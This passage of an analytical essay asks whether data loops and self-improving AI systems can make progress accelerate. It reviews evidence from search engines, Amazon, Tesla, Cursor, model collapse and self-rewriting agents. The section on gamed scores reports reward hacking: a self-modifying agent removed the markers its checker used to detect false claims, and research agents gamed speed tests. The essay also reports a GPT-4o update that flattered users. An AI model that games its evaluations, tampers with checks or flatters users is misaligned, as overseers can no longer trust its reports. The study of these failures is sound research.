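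If acceleration disappears once compute, staff and market size are held constant, data alone do not drive it. A wider loop through investment could still exist.

### Test 5: does one central pool beat several separate ones?

One way to test this is to divide a million users at random into ten groups, train a separate system on each group's data, and compare them with one system trained on all the data. Each small system has a tenth of the data, so the scaling law predicts that its reducible error should be 26% higher if b is 0.1 and 91% higher if b is 0.28. All eleven systems should get the same amount of compute, or the central one may perform better because it had more training.

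A further comparison should let the product learn from each customer's own history. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes this *within-user learning* from *across-user learning*, which pools different customers' data. Both make a product better with use, so they can look alike from outside. An assistant that has spent months learning how one firm works is hard to replace, as Patel points out, but that firm's records may be useless to anyone else. The assistant's owner would then have loyal customers without a central system that learns from all of them.

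Random groups test only the benefit of size. Groups divided by region or profession would also show whether varied experience helps or whether specialised systems do better. The experiment should also include bad data, because a central pool exposes every user to the same contamination. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers a company whose rival recruits malicious users to choose poor outputs, which then become training data.

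If separate systems perform as well as the central one, or if each customer's own history provides nearly all the benefit, the large company's advantage does not come from pooling data.

### Test 6: does each generation learn more from the same data and compute?

The decisive test for recursion is to fix a dataset and a compute budget, train a new model from scratch with the learning procedure behind each generation of the product, and measure each model's error on cases collected afterwards. If the third generation's procedure learns as much from 500,000 records as the second's did from a million, learning has improved. With b = 0.28, that improvement cuts reducible error by 17.6%, the same as doubling the data, without adding customers.

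Repeating the comparison with several dataset sizes would show whether the curve has become lower or steeper. If the statistics of the data fix the exponent, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* argues, a better procedure can lower the curve but not make it steeper. Each such gain would be like a one-time increase in data, so continued progress would need a series of them.

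Old data can easily leak into this experiment. A new model benefits indirectly from its predecessor's training data if it starts from the predecessor's weights or trains on text the predecessor generated. Engineers may also have tuned the newer procedure to the frozen dataset, so a second dataset they have never used is a useful check.

Better learning is recursive only if people would not have found the same improvements without the system. The final step is to compare the learning procedures produced by research teams that use the current system and its pooled data with those produced by similar teams that work without them. Repeating this with each new system would show whether better systems contribute larger improvements. Farboodi and Veldkamp's model gives a reason to look for this link. In the model, better predictions alone can't sustain growth, because errors can't fall below zero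 and some events remain unpredictable. Growth can continue if data help to develop new technology.

If every generation learns equally well from the frozen dataset, the company has been scaling a fixed procedure. If later generations learn better but the teams without the system do just as well, human research explains the improvement. Either result would refute the claim that the pool is learning to learn, even if the company passed the other five tests.

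## Evidence from search engines, retailers, vehicle fleets and web data

Search engines provide the best evidence on the data loop, because they record every query and click, and several research teams have measured how useful those records are. When someone clicks the third result for a query, the engine can move that result up for the next person. Researchers often measure the quality of results by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

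### How much search results improve with data

Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, used records from Yahoo and found that results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it. The click-through rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points between the first search and the 5,000th. Results also improved faster when Yahoo had more information about individual users. But records of past searches make it hard to separate the effect of data from how easy the query is, because a common query such as "facebook" is also easy to answer.

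Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, avoided this problem with an experiment. Cliqz, a small German search engine, kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of click data, from all of it down to a thousandth. Human raters then scored results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing where the results came from. For popular queries, quality stopped rising at about 20% of Cliqz's data. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was still rising at 100%. With all its data, Cliqz roughly matched Google on popular queries but fell well behind on rare ones.

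The curve for rare queries may look steeper than it is. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved the number of clicks recorded for each result and rounded down, so a result with a single click lost it. A random half of the data would have kept about half of those clicks. Klein and colleagues point to two effects in the opposite direction, since a company with less data would also train a worse algorithm and have noisier click counts.

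This experiment addresses the first part of the test, whether more data helps, but not whether better results bring in more data. Cliqz collected click data through a browser and a browser extension that recorded searches on any engine, including Google, so its supply of data didn't depend on people using Cliqz to search.

Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, measured the value of external data to a smaller Chinese search engine that had been using data from the market leader. Cutting off this data for some users reduced the click-through rate on search suggestions by 4.6%.

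### Whether better results attract more searches

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied both halves of the loop. For the first half, they followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and counted only changes in click-through rate caused by changes in ranking. Each doubling of data raised the click-through rate by roughly the same amount. With access to Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. That is a 5.5% improvement from several times as much data, which puts the exponent b at no more than about 0.04. For the loop to accelerate, a 1% improvement in quality would have to bring in at least 25% more data.

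A field experiment with 2,354 people tested the second half of the loop, in which better results attract more users. Some Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated the results as worse, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 9 points.

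Allcott and colleagues combine the two halves and calculate that feedback through data adds only about 1% to the effect of anything else that changes market share. This gives a direct estimate of bg, the combined strength of the two halves. Repeated passes through the loop multiply an initial change by 1/(1 − bg), so a 1% increase means bg is about 0.01, a hundredth of what acceleration requires. With the largest response to quality that fits the experiment, the feedback is stronger but still minor.

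Habit and unfamiliarity with Bing contributed far more to Google's market share than data did. A third of the Google users who accepted money to try Bing kept using it when they were free to choose. If everyone were attentive, knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Sharing Google's data with Bing would leave Google's share unchanged at 88.9%, to one decimal place.

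The estimate covers only desktop computers in the United States. The half that concerns data, which Allcott and colleagues call more speculative than the rest, is based on new queries on one search engine. Microsoft supplied the search records, three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google.

### The Google search case

In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia took a more favourable view of the loop, describing a "dazzling flywheel of queries and quality" that works for Google and against its rivals. Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. In a week's sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. One of Google's main ranking systems uses 13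 months of clicks and queries, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

The court objected that the study by Allcott and colleagues left out mobile search, where Google has 94.9% of queries and Bing 1.3%. This is a fair objection to the size of the estimate. Google's mobile share is 73 times Bing's, a gap of about six doublings of data, so Bing might gain considerably more from Google's data on mobile than on desktop.

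The ruling is weaker evidence that the loop is self-sustaining. Exclusive contracts with companies such as Apple sent about half of all US queries to Google, so default settings brought in much of its data. Search executives testified that better results keep users coming back, but the court did not measure how many more queries a given improvement brings. It had to decide whether Google's advantage was large and partly unlawful, and neither depends on whether progress accelerates.

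The court ordered Google to share some user-interaction data and a one-time snapshot of information from its web index with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that Google wants the appeals court to overturn the sharing requirement and to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from it. An OpenAI witness had testified that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on uncommon queries, the kind for which Cliqz needed more data. If the sharing goes ahead, changes in rivals' quality and market share would test the loop much better than any study so far.

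### A lasting lead without acceleration

A company can keep its lead for years even if its data loop is far too weak to make its progress accelerate. Suppose two search engines gain half a point of quality with each doubling of data, and one has eight times as much data as the other. If both double their data every year, the leader stays one and a half points ahead indefinitely. Both improve at a constant rate, and each needs twice as much new data as the year before to make the same gain.

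Hagiu and Wright show that the size of a data advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve, how much data each firm already has and what customers believe. Beliefs matter because someone who expects a product to attract users and improve has a reason to choose it before it is the best. In *Data-enabled learning*, they conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker than direct ones and less likely to lock customers in. They also warn that forcing a leading firm to share data can hurt customers.

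Market dominance can even slow progress. In Pruefer and Schottmueller's model, as Klein and colleagues describe it, a small firm pays more for each improvement because it has less data, and the leader can copy the result cheaply. The small firm therefore has little reason to invest, so the leader is under little pressure to improve quickly.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

A retailer can gather more data by tracking each product for longer or by selling more products. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) tested how both affected Amazon's demand forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*. Statistical theory predicts that the error associated with each kind of data shrinks with the square root of the amount, so four times as much data should halve it. Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns. Having more products in a category made almost no difference,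 with a few exceptions.

This weakens the loop, because longer sales histories are what help, and Amazon can't accumulate them any faster. A better forecast might increase sales or attract more sellers, but it can't produce two years of sales history in one year. Amazon can add products more quickly, but this improves forecasts very little. So g is zero for longer histories, and b is close to zero for more products.

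Bajari and colleagues also found that Amazon's forecasts improved over the years even after accounting for both kinds of data, which suggests gains from new models and better technology. These gains look like the result of a better learning procedure, which the sixth part of the test covers. The study gives no evidence that the forecasting system helped design its own replacement.

### Tesla's fleet

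Tesla makes the best-known claim about a data loop in the physical world. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in 2016 that worldwide regulatory approval for self-driving would take about six billion miles of driving. In January 2026, when Tesla reported more than seven billion miles driven with its driver-assistance software, Musk said that safe unsupervised driving would take about ten billion. These are company claims, and total mileage doesn't measure how much the next billion miles will improve the software.

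Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in a 2021 conference talk that the company selected its data using 221 triggers that engineers wrote for unusual events, such as a disagreement between radar and camera. When a trigger fired, the car sent back a short video. After seven rounds of collecting and retraining, Tesla had a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would cover that much in about four minutes. So the scarce data was footage of unusual events, much as data on rare queries is scarce in search.

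Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has come closer to measuring the first part of the test. In a 2025 technical report based on 500,000 hours of driving, its researchers found that predictions of how traffic will move improve with training compute according to a power law. To make the best use of extra compute, they had to increase the model's size 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. This is again a company's own result, and it doesn't show whether better driving brings in more data.

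There is little sign of that second link at Tesla. Its reported deliveries of new cars fell in both 2024 and 2025 while its driving software improved. Prices and competition also affect car sales, so the fall doesn't prove that g is zero. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 with a few hundred cars. Tesla had sold more than a million cars by then but still needed a driver in each one. Waymo's laser sensors, detailed maps and limited service area may have mattered more than how much data either company had.

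### Assistants and coding tools

Some companies already retrain their AI products on what users do. The coding tool Cursor suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), its developer says the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. Training rewards suggestions that programmers accept and penalises ones they reject. It takes about two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step.

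According to the company, a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but a much smaller advance than learning to program better.

This loop has a very short generation time, but its data go out of date almost at once because the training method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions. Each new version therefore needs a fresh batch. More users fill a batch faster, but older records don't stay as useful as new ones. The company's figures don't show how the tool would perform with half as many users, or how many programmers the improvement attracted.

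User feedback can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

### AI-written text in the training pool

Language models also affect their successors through the web, because people publish what the models write and developers collect it as training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

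Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A successor model trained only on that sample may never produce the fact, and if it doesn't, no later generation can recover it. Such a loop therefore loses the uncommon data that were most valuable in the search experiments.

But the experiment replaced nearly all the old data in every round, which developers don't need to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text, the model deteriorated much less. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when each generation's text is added to everything that came before. In its simplest mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data is replaced, but never exceeds 1.64 times its original value if all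 the data is kept.

That is a convincing reply to the prediction of inevitable collapse, but it gives no reason to expect improvement, because even in the better case the error never falls below its starting value. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) shows that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, and that share stays fixed, making the dataset larger can eventually stop helping. The two results are compatible because errors can stay bounded even when more data no longer reduces them.

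The loop of training models on AI-generated text can improve them if the text is checked first. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering synthetic data through a verifier improves a model at first, but repeated training eventually pulls it towards the verifier's knowledge. So this loop, too, needs an independent check, which unfiltered web text usually lacks.

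### Training tasks that companies buy

AI companies also pay for data that ordinary users would not produce. Suppliers hire programmers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to build *training environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and is scored by a program or against a marking guide. One might be a copy of an accounting program with a hundred sets of books to correct. In September 2025 the news site TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

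This pool grows with spending, so a company with few users and rich investors can build a large one. A rival may be able to buy similar tasks from the same suppliers. If prices stay constant, a company has to double its spending every year to keep the pool doubling.

Training tasks also become less useful as models improve. Common forms of reinforcement learning compare a model's better attempts at a task with its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds. Developers then need harder tasks, which usually take experts longer to write. Cheaper training environments could offset this, especially if models can create their own tasks.

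The wider loop through investment could still operate here if better models earn revenue that pays for more tasks. Whether it accelerates depends on how much each task improves the model and how much revenue that improvement brings. Companies' spending totals don't show either amount.

### Verdicts on each case

None of these cases shows data compounding by itself:

| Case | Main evidence | Parts of the test it addresses | Verdict |
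|---|---|---|---|
| Search, popular queries | Cliqz stopped improving at about 20% of its data | 1 | Saturating |
| Search, rare queries | Cliqz was still improving with all its data | 1 | Still improving, with diminishing returns |
| Desktop search as a whole | Feedback adds about 1% to changes in market share | 1, 2 and 3 | Saturating, with bg around 0.01 |
| Amazon, longer histories | Better forecasts, with diminishing returns | 1 | Saturating |
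| Amazon, more products | Almost no effect on forecasts | 1 and 5 | No loop found |
| Tesla's fleet | Company totals and an account of how it selects data | None directly | Unknown |
| Cursor's suggestions | Company figures before and after retraining | None directly | Unknown |
| AI-written web text | Decline if it replaces real data, limited harm if real data stay | 1 | No compounding without an independent check |
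| Purchased training tasks | Reports of spending | None directly | Unknown, and driven by budgets rather than users |

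## Experiments with systems that change how they learn

A search engine can improve as it collects more clicks, even if the way it learns from them stays the same. In the experiments below, the software changes part of how it learns. In every experiment, the researchers kept something fixed, usually the model's weights or the rule for deciding which changes to keep, and this limited how much each system could improve.

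### Learned optimisers

Standard optimisers adjust a model's weights with short formulas written by people. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network. At each step, the network took in the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and output a change to each weight. A fixed, hand-written optimiser trained this network to lower the model's total loss over a run of 100 steps.

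The learned optimiser beat the standard formulas on the kinds of problem it was trained on, including small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It still worked when the digit network was twice as wide, but failed when the researchers changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. The researchers also didn't use the learned optimiser to train its own successor, so the experiment had only one round.

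In 2021, Metz and colleagues had a population of randomly initialised learned optimisers train one another, with no hand-written optimiser. Progress was slow at first and then sped up as the optimisers got better at training, so later rounds of self-improvement can gain more than earlier ones. But these optimisers started out nearly useless, and catching up with known methods is easier than going beyond them.

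### AlphaEvolve and automated training research

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the better ones go into the prompts for the next proposals. The models and the evaluator stay fixed during a run. Google trains Gemini using a routine that multiplies large matrices. AlphaEvolve made this routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

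Gemini therefore helped to train later versions of itself, but the gain was small. The two percentages imply that the routine took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. The change also did not alter how Gemini learned, since the same calculations finished sooner. The saving in engineers' time may matter more to the self-improvement loop, because work on such routines fell from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

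A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its next AI chips. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the second year's gain cannot be compared with the first.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released a simpler loop called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, including its architecture and optimiser, and trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the loss on unseen text falls. The data, the time limit and the measure of loss stay fixed. Karpathy reported that about 700 trials over two days produced around 20 useful changes. These also worked on a larger model, cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

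These edits improved a learning procedure by about 11%. But the agent that proposed them did not change, except that it had a longer record of past trials to read.

### Models that write their own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes its own notes on it as training text. For some tasks, it also chooses training settings. The system trains the model on the notes, tests it, and uses reinforcement learning to reward notes that lead to higher scores. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains, the step that turns this material into new weights is fixed. SEAL can therefore improve the material it trains on but can't develop a new way of learning from it.

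After training on the passages alone, a model with seven billion weights answered 33.5% of questions about them from memory. Training it on its own notes about the passages as well raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of practice at writing such notes raised it to 47.0%. The second gain is a real but narrow improvement in the model's ability to improve itself. Further rounds of practice added less and less, and training on new passages made the model worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

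Other systems generate their own training problems. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2025, one model writes and solves short programming problems, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. Training changes the weights, but the types of problem and the training algorithm stay fixed. A model with seven billion weights improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests by 10.2 points.

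R-Zero, from Huang and colleagues in the same year, trains two copies of a model in turn, one to set hard problems and one to solve them. It has no interpreter to check answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Over three rounds, a model with four billion weights gained 6.5 points in mathematics, but 5.5 of them came in the first round. The problems got harder, and the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

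### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's theoretical design with trial runs. It starts with one simple coding agent, made up of an existing language model and the code around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model, the test and the rules of the archive never change.

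After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the success rate on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were practical, such as replacing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. The agents in this version improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the later agents in the main run had become better at improving agents, which makes sense because improving an agent and solving coding problems both consist of editing code. The evidence is indirect, because the score measured only how well the agents solved coding problems.

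### One round of AIDE², step by step

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to AI research itself. Their system, AIDE², has an outer agent that rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does the research tasks. Each round works like this:

1. The outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looks at past versions of the inner agent and their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best one. The first version always built on its highest-scoring solution so far. The final version spreads its effort over five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution.
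2. The rewritten agent, running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, works through a set of tasks: training models, designing algorithms and improving other AI agents. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, so an agent can't raise its grade by spending more. It sees only a public score for each attempt.
3. The agent submits one solution per task. A private test scores these solutions on data the agent has never seen, and the average is the agent's grade.
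4. If the grade is the highest yet, the rewrite becomes the version that the outer agent edits next. Otherwise the previous best stays in place.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them set a new best grade. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that people at Weco AI had developed over two years. The first two successes came within six attempts, while the other five took 79 more, or about 16 each. Two further runs produced only two and four successes.

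Much of the progress came from better use of a limited budget. The first version put its full history into most prompts, so the prompts kept growing. The final version used short summaries, and its prompts were 7 to 50 times smaller on the four outside tests. It matched or beat the company's agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, which the tasks used for selection did not cover.

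The outer agent never changed during this run, so the improver itself was no better at the end.

### Better products and better improvers

Liu and colleagues, who distinguish a product from its improver, class AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's loop as systems that change only the product. To show that an improver has got better, researchers have to give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the gains. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets a stricter test for recursion, in which the new improver must revise itself into an even better one. Without that second step, an experiment may show only a one-time upgrade.

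Srikanth and colleagues made the first comparison in what they call an ignition test. They put the inner agent from step 47 in the outer role and compared it with the company's agent in that role. Each had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the AI-designed agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The AI-designed agent levelled off after about 20 steps and the human-designed one after about 40, but the runs varied too much to show that the AI-designed agent was faster. More runs would have been too expensive.

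Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, found a clearer difference. They extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents could also rewrite the procedure for proposing changes, part of which had previously been fixed in place. The agents practised on two tasks, predicting which research papers conferences would accept and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. While practising, the agents added a memory for lessons from past attempts and a tool for tracking results.

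The researchers then froze the evolved improvers and used them on a new task, building programs to grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 attempts, the graders they built reached a typical accuracy of 63%, while those built by the original improver stayed at zero. Transferring only the improver gave almost the same result, 62%, and transferring only the part that solves tasks gave 10%. So the improver itself had got better, and the improvement carried over to a new subject.

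The zero exaggerates the gap, because the starting grader failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. In a longer test of 200 rounds, in which improvers could keep changing, runs that began with an evolved agent reached 64% and runs that began with the original reached 61%, a difference within the noise. Starting with an evolved agent made progress faster but hardly changed the final score.

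Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, followed improvement over more rounds. Their system lets a model write training data for itself, edit its scaffold and adjust its own weights. A set of instructions determines which of these the system does next, and another agent revises the instructions after each round. That agent's weights, the tests and the rules for accepting changes stay fixed.

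The first round raised an openly available Qwen model's average score on four coding, science and mathematics tests by 10.9 points. For the second round, Tan and colleagues gave the same improved model to both the original improver and the revised one. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one 7.2. By the fifth round, the model was gaining 1.4 points per round with revised improvers and 0.7 without them, for total gains of 26.2 and 20.7 points. Revised improvers therefore produced larger gains, but those gains still shrank over successive rounds. The comparison leaves out the cost of revising the improver, which Tan and colleagues counted separately.

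| System | Later rounds compared with earlier ones | Evidence of a better improver |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimiser, 2016 | Only one round | Not tested |
| Optimisers that train each other, 2021 | Faster at first, from a random start | Yes, up to a point |
| AlphaEvolve | No comparable figures | Not tested |
| Karpathy's loop | No figures for each round | Not tested |
| SEAL | Smaller gains after two rounds | Yes, at writing notes |
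| R-Zero | Most of the gain in the first round | Not tested separately |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Continued gains over 80 rounds | Indirect |
| AIDE² | Successes rarer after the first two | Inconclusive |
| Hyperagents | Faster start, similar finish | Yes, in one transfer to a new subject |
| MetaRSI | Smaller gains by the fifth round | Yes, in one direct comparison |

The language-model experiments show an improver getting better, but the clearest cases each involve only a single direct comparison. None shows a series of improvers in which each makes a larger gain than the last.

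### Gamed scores, lost variety and gains that don't transfer

A loop that keeps any change that raises a score will also keep changes that exploit flaws in the scoring. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect such claims.

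In AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents gamed their score, using low-level routines for AI chips. The agents saw how fast each routine ran in isolation, and the researchers checked whether the speed-up held up in a real training run. The first agent gamed the score in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the company's agent. The decline is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but 32% is still high.

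Even when a system doesn't game its test, picking the best of many noisy scores makes progress look larger than it is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design small programs that monitor a model's internal activity. One job generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Performance on held-out data typically lagged behind the score being optimised, and people had to find out why before starting a larger run. Replacing the test with another AI model may not help, because biases that the generator and the evaluator share can reinforce existing errors (*CARE*, 2026).

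Self-improvement loops can also lose variety if they keep only the newest agent, and one bad change can then hold back everything that follows. In Hyperagents, removing the archive of earlier agents cut the median score for predicting paper acceptances from 0.71 to zero. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. An agent's current score therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful its descendants will be.

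How well gains transfer between tasks varies a lot. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot's problems, nearly as many as the agent evolved on Polyglot. But evolving an agent on Polyglot raised the success rate on SWE-bench only from 20% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues moved agents from the older system to mathematics grading, the agents produced no useful improvement, even though people had adapted that system to its earlier tasks by hand.

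Most of these experiments were also in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on such checks, so most of these systems are open to Salvaggio's doubt about whether such progress carries over to work that is harder to check.

### Whether stronger models would change the result

Defenders of the intelligence explosion argument can reply that these loops are too small and their models too weak to show what a leading company could do. The best support for this reply comes from STOP, an early experiment that used a language model to improve a program that improves programs, including itself. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Anyone who tested only the weaker models would have concluded that the loop didn't work.

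Absolute Zero provides similar evidence, since its gains grew from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, compares self-improving AI today with image generation ten years ago. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), he says that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. He has also co-founded a company to build such systems.

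Tan and colleagues also ran their loop on six leading models, which partly tests this reply. The models could change their scaffolds but not their weights. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line, the average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3 over three rounds, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. Because scores can't go above 100, a fairer measure is the share of remaining failures each round removed, which was about 37%, then 22%, then 12%. For the much weaker Qwen model, the first round removed only 11%.

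Stronger models gained far more from the first round, as defenders of the argument would expect. But their gains shrank quickly after that, even allowing for the ceiling. The remaining tasks may have been the hardest ones, or the scaffold may have had little left to improve.

The computer scientist Zitong Yang, whom Schlak also interviewed, thinks the main obstacle is instead that people still have to decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results. A stronger model might be better at choosing what to improve and at judging the results, but higher scores on tasks that people have chosen and computers can check don't show that it is.

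The defenders' strongest reply is that nearly all the agents that rewrote code were built around a model they could not retrain. Their results fit Ord's expectation that redesigning a scaffold would bring only limited gains. A fuller test would let an agent help train a new model, run the improved agent on that model, and repeat with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues considered letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own training code, but left this for later because training a large model takes so much computation.

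## The objection that current AI learns too poorly

Several leading AI researchers think current AI is missing something important. A human researcher gets better at research by doing it, but nearly all the AI products people use run on models whose weights stay the same from one project to the next. These models also needed far more data than a person does to reach their current abilities, and their training works best on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such systems might keep improving at familiar tasks and still be bad at discovery, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

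### The researchers behind the objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects mainly to the fixed weights of current AI. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says of AI assistants that "their weights never change", and finds it strange to claim PhD-level expertise for a system that no longer learns. He and Javed, his former student, base their argument on what they call the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it is always a rough approximation and has to keep changing to suit the part of the world the agent is in.

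Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, is more concerned with how well skills carry over to new situations. In the 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and also does well. He thinks the second will probably have the better career. He says models are like the first, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

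Sutskever also cites an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about data: a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours.

In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said that AI agents "don't have continual learning" and that fixing this and other gaps would take about a decade. He soon became more optimistic about agents. According to The Decoder, he thought that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that December. But better coding doesn't show that agents can learn continually.

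Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), also attributes much recent progress to training on "automatically verifiable rewards". Dubach explains in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a later Karpathy talk, that tasks with checkable answers therefore improve fastest. The same model can excel at mathematics and still give bad advice on whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away.

Chollet argued against the whole idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, but his criticism is now narrower. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that leading models can still reason only within the areas their knowledge covers.

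### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet's own tests now provide some of the best evidence against that criticism. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

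The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the "notes only" column, the scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. In the other column, it also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves.

| Model | Results published | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
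|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | No figure |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. So a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar task from less experience than a typical person needs, at least when the task is a small game with consistent rules.

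Sutton claimed in the podcast that no AI system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed qualified this, saying that none does so with abstractions it has discovered itself. Astra's rules and shorthand look like a counterexample, though they describe a very small world.

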